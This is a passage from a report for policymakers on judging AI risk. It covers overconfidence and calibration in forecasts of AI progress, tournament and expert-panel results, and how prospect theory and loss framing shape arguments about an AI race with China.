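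The list should start with general entries, such as "An AI system gains control of critical infrastructure," and the team should judge how likely each entry is before it judges any story about how it could happen. Members can then write out several such stories and check that none gets a higher probability than the entry it belongs to. This helps keep the team from overestimating a danger because one story is gripping, or dismissing it because one story is silly.

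The team can list the number of people affected and what would be lost afterwards beside each outcome, since Schubert and colleagues found that a brief reminder of the future changed many answers. It shouldn't expect this to change the budget, because Coleman and colleagues' participants lowered their thresholds but didn't change their priorities. The team will do better to agree, before it estimates anything, how probable an outcome of a given size must be to warrant a proper investigation.

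It also helps to record whether each item came from an incident, a laboratory result, a theoretical argument, or a film a member saw. An item from a film can stay if someone finds a mechanism by which it could happen. For reassuring items, the record should include the number of trials and the kind of system tested. A year without trouble from a customer-service chatbot is good evidence about that chatbot but almost no evidence about an agent that can write and run its own code.

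## Forecasting AI progress without overconfidence

Laws take years to pass and take effect, and safeguards take months to build, so legislators and developers have to act on forecasts of how soon an AI system could cause a particular harm. Researchers can now check many past forecasts about AI against events. AI capabilities have improved faster than most forecasts predicted. Whether the forecasters were also overconfident is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it.

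### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence means overrating one's performance, one's rank among others, or the precision of one's beliefs. Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished these three errors in 2008 because researchers had used one word for all of them and obtained results that seemed to conflict. On hard tasks, for example, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe others did better.

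An engineer overestimates their performance if they expect to finish a safety test in two weeks and need six. A company overrates its rank if it believes its safety work is the best in the industry when it is average. An official is overprecise if they are 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2040 and 2045, with no evidence to support so narrow a range.

Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for forecasting. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, consider it especially harmful in leaders, because leaders who are too certain trust their intuitions and see less need for advisers. It also misleads the people who listen to them. In an experiment they describe, researchers told randomly chosen people that they had done very well on a maths test and told the others that they had done poorly. Both groups then performed about equally on a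 second test. Observers who knew the feedback was random still bet money on the more confident group. A committee could easily make the same mistake by trusting a witness who names a year for human-level AI over one who gives a thirty-year range.

### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on half of all days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

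The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and confident forecasts that prove correct. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and a group of experts had given it 8.6%. Their scores, and the score of an imaginary forecaster who said 50%, are:

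- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84
- A 50% forecast: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

If AI had failed to win gold, the same forecasts would have scored 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.25. Forecasting 2.3% instead of 8.6% could therefore improve a forecaster's score by less than 0.01 if AI failed, or worsen it by 0.12 if AI won. The lower forecast has a better expected score only if the true chance of gold is below about 5.5%.

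Forecasters who state more or less confidence than they have should expect a worse Brier score. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on what they state, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating q gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

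A single bad score is little evidence that a forecaster is overprecise, since events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries. It takes many scored forecasts to tell overprecision from bad luck, preferably about things that don't all depend on one cause.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, but its forum series, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses the two numbers. Over four stages, participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups still disagreed about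 extinction at the end.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
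| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Every figure is below 50%, so someone who had answered 50% to all four questions would have beaten both groups on each of them. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four. They show that both groups expected slower progress than occurred. They also suggest that the superforecasters in particular were overconfident, but one surprise is weak evidence for that.

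Experts were ahead on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

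Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

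The participants underestimated AI progress but were too hopeful about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A policymaker who read only the AI results might move every technology forecast a few years earlier, which would make the climate forecasts worse.

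The most accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term danger. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks. On this evidence, neither people who fear extinction nor people who dismiss it can claim the support of the better forecasters. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

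### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began in 2025, regularly asks the same group of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consults only one expert will therefore get too narrow a range, even if that expert acknowledges their own uncertainty.

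Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added only two. Even so, the forecast for 2030 was far too low.

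The same thing happened in spring 2026 with the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes with a given success rate, here 80%. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

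The panel's long-range forecasts are harder to fault. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the desk work in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People often quote only 2050, which leaves out the 26-year spread and the condition. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

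Members do change their minds, but slowly. They rated how much AI will have mattered by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The institute also misreported one set of answers. It had given panel members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked them to predict what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. One of the report's authors at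 first defended the wording, but the institute then corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

Critics also objected that the "slow" description was ambitious, since it had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. They said that offering it as the lowest option could push answers upward. The way researchers ask for an estimate can also greatly change the answer when the number is small. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

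### Too slow or too sure

A forecast of AI progress is too slow when its central estimate is later or lower than the actual result. A forecaster is overconfident when results fall outside their stated ranges more often than they said they would. If someone expected an AI system to score 30% on a test, with a 90% range of 10% to 70%, and it scored 60%, their forecast was too slow but not overconfident.

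The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher who asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, readers gave a 90% confidence interval, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. When they predicted how well the best AI system would do against human contestants in a programming competition, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. If the readers had been well calibrated on that question, about 90% of their ranges would have contained the answer. Carlini could therefore tell that they were overprecise two years before anyone would know the answer.

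Carlini saw the same pattern across the other questions, both among people who expected AI to transform everything and among those who thought it was a fad. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. An answer of "between 0 and 100%" to the competition question was certain to be right, but few people wanted to look that ignorant. Carlini's readers chose to take part and had nothing at stake, so officials or professional analysts might do better. His results don't show whether the forecasts were too slow.

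In the broadest review of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a year) by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The scenario *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace, though many readers had thought it wildly fast.

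Todd also scored his own forecasts. As a LEAP member in August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts on related subjects are too few to judge his calibration, but they fit the general pattern of underestimating AI progress.

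Mathematics surprised people even more. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes result holds, it is consistent with LEAP's forecast, but anyone who planned around that forecast would have expected to wait much longer.

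Forecasts have also predicted progress too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, lists prominent public predictions and had marked five as settled by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most prominent claims and does not distinguish predictions that come true a few months late from those that never come true, so its results are compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too early. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

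The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. It reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, forecast how AI would do by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
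| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Apart from the one for Cybench, these forecasts were fairly close, and the one for software was too high. The group was far from typical. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Many may have expected fast progress from the start, and progress in 2025 matched that expectation. Still, the group came within a point of the FrontierMath result a year ahead, while Todd's forecast, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel's, was already too low by the end of 2025. Researchers should therefore be careful about blaming human psychology in general when forecasts underestimate progress, because much depends on whom they ask.

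The group forecast AI's consequences less accurately than its test scores. It expected three leading developers to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but they had $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. It put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high", which OpenAI did. Many had argued, probably correctly, that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave useful help to someone with basic training. Epoch AI's review compared median forecasts with results, so it can't show whether individual forecasters were overconfident.

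### Growth that multiplies

One reason forecasts underestimate AI progress is exponential growth bias, the tendency to guess too low when a quantity grows by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who see the first few numbers of such a series and continue it by intuition give estimates that are far too low.

Todd thinks he made a related mistake in reading test scores, treating a rise from, say, 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. Suppose a model's score rises that much in six months. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64% two years later, whereas someone who expected two more points every six months would predict 12%.

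Scores can't double forever, because they stop at 100%. A common way to allow for this is to double the odds instead, meaning the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. A score of 2% is 2 solved for every 98 failed. If those odds double every six months, the score rises to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. Growth in the score looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although the odds double at the same rate throughout. If each doubling of the odds counts as an equal step, the gain from 2% to 4% is nearly as big as the gain from 10% to 20%, while the gain from 10% to 12% is less than a third of either.

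Exponential growth bias only partly explains slow AI forecasts. Many of the people whose revenue forecasts Epoch AI examined expected exponential growth but underestimated its rate. They predicted that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Todd also had another reason for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something in between. That was a reasonable hedge at the time and would be hard to call a bias, even though it turned out too slow.

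Extending a curve can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress, because a rate that has held for three years may depend on money, chips or electricity that companies can't keep multiplying. The 2022 forecasters would have been more accurate on average across 38 questions if they had followed trends more closely, but that doesn't show when a particular trend will stop holding.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong policy

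The pace of AI progress directly affects estimates of how dangerous AI is. In May and June 2026, LEAP members estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
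|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose an official accepts the 2050 figures of 1% risk under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress and, for simplicity, considers only these two cases. If the official gives rapid progress a 10% chance, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. At a 50% chance, it is 3%, so underestimating the chance of rapid progress makes the risk estimate too low. An official who is certain of slow progress will plan for a 1% risk and, seeing no reason for a second plan, will probably prepare nothing for rapid progress.

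Errors of timing do harm even when everyone agrees on the danger. Suppose a legislature expects AI systems to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2030, as the median LEAP expert did in spring 2026, and schedules mandatory security checks for that year. If systems reach that level in 2027, the country will have them for three years without the checks. Forecasters can also misjudge when governments will act. LEAP's experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because the models were already out, but it came much sooner than many on the panel would have expected.

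Forecasting progress too early can cause harm of its own. A health ministry that had believed the prediction about radiologists and stopped training them would now be short of doctors. Caution based on an inflated forecast could also delay benefits. In LEAP's latest wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many panel members doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of these deaths, but the benefits lost by slowing AI down could still be large.

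### Planning with forecasts that may be wrong

A forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask what usually happened in them before considering what is special about the new one. The success of the two simple algorithms in the 2022 tournament is a good reason to do this. Choosing the class is difficult, though. A forecaster who compares AI to energy technologies will expect delays, while one who looks at recent AI benchmarks will expect rapid gains. It makes sense to try several classes and make the forecast's range wide enough to cover their different answers.

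Forecasters should usually give wider ranges than feels natural. Moore and Bazerman mention research in which people seem wildly overconfident when asked how sure they are of one answer, but less so when they estimate the likelihood of each of many possible answers. An agency could therefore ask its advisers to spread 100 points over periods such as "before 2028", "2028 to 2030" and "2031 to 2035", instead of asking for a single year. A scoring rule also has to penalize width, because a very wide range is safe but nearly useless, like the range of $2 billion to $20 trillion that one of Carlini's readers gave for the value of the top laboratory. A standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose two people had forecast the FrontierMath result for September 2026, one with a range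 of 25% to 45% and the other with 15% to 95%. The result was 94%, so the first gets 20 + 20 × 49 = 1,000 points and the second gets 80. If the result had been 40%, the first would have got 20 points and the second 80.

Forecasts can be scored only if people write them down in a form that can be checked against events, and someone later checks them. A ministry could require this of its own staff and of outside witnesses, and publish the record. It should also combine many people's forecasts, because the median forecast did much better than individual forecasters in 2022.

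AI systems are making forecasts much cheaper to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems matched superforecasters in summer 2026 on ForecastBench, its standing comparison of the two. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem. In a live contest, which avoids this problem, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that chance could easily explain it (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

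Policy questions are harder than the ones in these contests. A legislator wants to know how much a law would reduce a risk if it passed, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. People also struggle outside their strongest subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026 and judged that the technical ones had held up but the political and cultural ones mostly had not. Someone who accurately forecasts what models can do may therefore still be wrong about what governments and companies will do with them.

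Tying rules to measured capability instead of dates is the remedy that depends least on good forecasts. A law could require security checks once any model completes eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035. The requirement would take effect early if progress is fast and impose no needless burden if it stalls.

Such a rule still needs a small forecast, because preparation takes time. Suppose an agency needs inspectors in place when models reach a time horizon of eight hours, and hiring them takes a year. If the horizon doubles every six months, the agency has to start hiring when it reaches two hours, or half an hour if it doubles every three months. The agency therefore has to estimate the speed of progress over one year, which is much easier than naming the decade in which AGI will arrive. But Mythos doubled the record in a single step, so the trigger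 should leave some margin.

A rule triggered by a capability measurement also depends on who controls that measurement. One question in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for persuasion. The question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its safety framework in April 2025. A legal duty tied to that rating could no longer have been triggered. Legislators who want a capability trigger to last should write the test into the rule, name someone other than the developer to run it, and specify what replaces it once models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

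## Weighing possible losses against possible gains

An official who has a forecast of how likely an AI system is to cause harm or bring benefits still has to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. That judgement depends partly on which outcomes the official regards as losses. Two people with the same forecast and the same values can choose different policies because one compares outcomes with what the country has today and the other with what they expected it to have.

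### Prospect theory

In the economists' picture of choice, people care about how they end up. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 that people care instead about changes from a reference point, the state of affairs from which they measure gains and losses. They called their account prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it and put numbers to it, using the choices 25 graduate students made between gambles and sure amounts of money. For the median student, a change of x dollars had the value v(x):

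- Gains: v(x) = x^0.88
- Losses: v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The exponent 0.88 means each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, so a gain of $100 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $50. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. When students faced a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum, the median student would take it only if the possible win was at least $202.

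People also treat probabilities unevenly. Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss then gets a weight of about 11%, a 50% chance about 45%, and a 95% chance about 85%. The overall value of a simple gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. Gambles with several gains or several losses need an extra step, in which the weights depend on the chance of doing at least that well or that badly.

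The median student thought a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance was as bad as losing $84. Students would therefore pay more than the average loss of $5 to avoid the unlikely loss, but would rather gamble than pay the average loss of $95 to avoid the likely one. With gains they did the opposite. They valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78, so they would gamble on an unlikely gain but accept less than the average gain to secure a likely one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

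If officials behave like these students, one who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5% may make large sacrifices to avoid it, while one who is almost sure that a rival country will win may take a reckless gamble to prevent that. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, so the theory is little help in predicting how officials would respond to risks much smaller than 5%. The students also read their odds on a screen, and people who learn odds from experience often choose differently.

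### One choice from three reference points

Suppose a government can choose between a cautious AI policy, which is certain to bring benefits worth 50, and an all-out race, which brings either 100 or nothing with equal chances. Both average 50. The table shows the results of the 1992 formulas for three reference points.

| Reference point | Cautious policy | Race | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
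| Today (0) | Gain of 50: value 31 | Gain of 100 or nothing: value 24 | Caution |
| The cautious policy's result (50) | No change: value 0 | Gain of 50 or loss of 50: value −19 | Caution |
| An expected lead (100) | Loss of 50: value −70 | No change or loss of 100: value −59 | Race |

In the top row, a gain of 50 has the value 50^0.88, or 31. A gain of 100 has the value 58, which the weight of 0.42 for a 50% chance reduces to 24. In the bottom row, the official already counts on a lead of 100, so the cautious policy feels like a certain loss of 50, which has the value −2.25 × 31, or −70. The race carries a 50% chance of losing 100, which has the value −2.25 × 58 × 0.45, or −59. The rows differ only in their reference point. In every row, the cautious policy leaves the government with 50, and the race leaves it with either 100 or nothing.

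The students' choices fit the top and bottom rows. The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, less than a sure $50, and considered an even chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42, which is better than a sure loss of $50.

The official would switch from caution to racing even without loss aversion. If the factor of 2.25 were 1, caution in the bottom row would have a value of −31 and racing a value of −26, so the official would still prefer racing. This is because a loss of 100 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 50, and because people give a 50% chance less than half the weight of certainty. Loss aversion matters in the middle row, where racing could bring a gain or a loss. With a factor of 1, racing would have a value of −1 instead of −19, and the official would hardly care which policy the government chose.

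By the same formulas, the race becomes more attractive to the official once the expected lead passes about 75, which is less than the whole prize.

Prospect theory does not specify which reference point an official will use. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed, and *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), a reply in a later dispute, suggests that people may use several reference points at once. This makes the theory much better at explaining a choice afterwards than at predicting one. A critic can always explain a government's decision to race by saying that it was counting on the lead, so the critic needs separate evidence of what officials expected.

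### The disease problem

A framing effect is a change of choice caused by describing the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, asks people to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group of participants chose between these programmes:

- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

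A second group chose between the same programmes in other words:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, while 78% of the second group chose the gamble. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths and the word "die" sets it at no deaths, so the first group saw gains and the second saw losses.

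Some of the effect may come from how people read the question. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the phrase doesn't mention the other 400. If so, the two groups weren't choosing between exactly the same options. A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. A listener who hears that America might "lose" its lead in AI learns that the speaker thinks America is ahead, and may reasonably take that into account.

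*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of framing effect. The disease problem is an example of risky choice framing, which describes the outcomes of gambles as gains or losses. Attribute framing describes one property in a good or bad light, as when a developer says that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests rather than that it lets one in a hundred through. Goal framing describes the consequences of acting or failing to act. A politician who says "we will lose the race if we regulate" is mainly using goal framing, so the disease problem is only indirect evidence about how well that sentence works.

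### "We will lose the race" and "we will lose the cures"

American officials often describe AI policy as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this contest has become a central argument against regulation in the United States. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When President Trump took office, he rescinded an earlier order on AI safeguards and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the administration's aim to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Pew Research Center (2026), Trump has said the country "must have the most powerful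 AI systems in the world".

Most of these statements are about winning, which sounds like a gain, but "sustain" and "maintain" set the reference point at a lead the country already has, so even a tie is a loss. In autumn 2026 Trump said openly that his worry about AI was losing the race. Companies have used similar language with the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war". The advertisement linked to a letter warning of the country falling behind.

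In *A Behavioral Economics Perspective on the Entrepreneurial State and Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy* (2024), the economist Jan Schnellenbach argues that governments can often win support for huge technology projects only by stressing what the country stands to lose. Americans backed the Apollo programme when they feared losing the space race to the Soviet Union, and they backed vaccine development during a pandemic that was killing people. In Germany, support for a €100 billion defence fund weakened as fewer people thought that Russia's war in Ukraine would spread west. Schnellenbach warns that people who fear a loss may accept any proposal that promises to prevent it, without asking whether another would do so more cheaply.

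His cases illustrate the idea but don't test it. People may have supported vaccines because vaccines save lives, and German voters may have lost interest in defence because they thought the danger had fallen. Someone who responds to a real threat isn't making an error. Racing to develop AI can likewise be a reasoned response to what a rival is doing.

The argument about cures seems to come more often from industry than from officials. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. LEAP's median expert expected 1.15 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. The reference point matters here too, because a campaigner can measure from the slow case and say that rapid progress would save that many lives, or measure from the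 rapid case and say that slow progress would kill that many people.

Those deaths would matter equally under either description. A legislator also needs to know how many of them a particular law would cause, and neither description includes that. A three-month testing requirement for the most capable models is unlikely to turn rapid progress into slow progress, so blaming it for all 1.15 million deaths greatly exaggerates its harm.

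### Experiments on AI policy

The experiments described here tested different arguments about the AI race on the public. They didn't compare matched gain and loss versions of one policy, so they can't show how loss framing affects views on AI policy. A proper test would randomly assign people to two groups and tell one what a country would gain from an AI policy and the other what it would lose without the policy, with identical consequences in both versions.

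The closest experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of Americans. All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
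- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good.

The article about staying ahead hardly changed anyone's views. The one that quoted Musk reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%, but the one that quoted Hawking had little effect, although it gave the same warning. If fear of war alone explained the drop, both articles should have reduced support. The difference may come from the speakers, from the appeal to common humanity, or from chance. Many participants also saw no conflict between investing more and cooperating with China, and answers on the two policies were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

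Two smaller experiments tested something close to this question. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described technologies to 199 Americans and varied who owned them and how advanced they were. Participants were less willing to have the government encourage a technology if a foreign country owned it, while the promise of great economic benefits made almost no difference. This could mean that people care more about dependence on foreigners than about a promised gain, but the foreign ownership and the economic benefits weren't matched in size, and 199 people is a small sample. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people from an online chat group how likely various forms of cooperation between America and China were, after telling about half of them to imagine a Chinese AI breakthrough. That group is too small and unusual to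 support a conclusion about voters, though it can suggest an idea for a proper study.

Polls are mixed on how much Americans fear losing the AI race. RAND asked 2,000 of them how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, and how concerned they would be if China led. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or more to each question, and 37% and 38%, respectively, answered 10. If people feared losing the lead much more than they valued having it, the second question might have produced higher answers, though importance and concern aren't the same thing. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead, a possible loss that the question stated explicitly.

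Research on advertising gives another reason not to assume that warning people about losses persuades them. In Scientific American's *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, the marketing researcher David Gal writes that messages about what people will lose are no more persuasive than messages about what they will gain. If this also holds for AI policy, warnings about losing to China may mostly please people who already agree with them.

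### Why loss aversion can cause delay or haste

Loss aversion makes decision-makers favour what they already have. Suppose a country leads in AI, and a pause would cost it 50 points of that lead but add 60 points of safety. The pause is worthwhile if gains and losses count equally. Under the 1992 formula, though, the added safety is valued at 37 and the lost lead at −70, so the country rejects the pause. It would accept only if the pause added at least about 126 points of safety.

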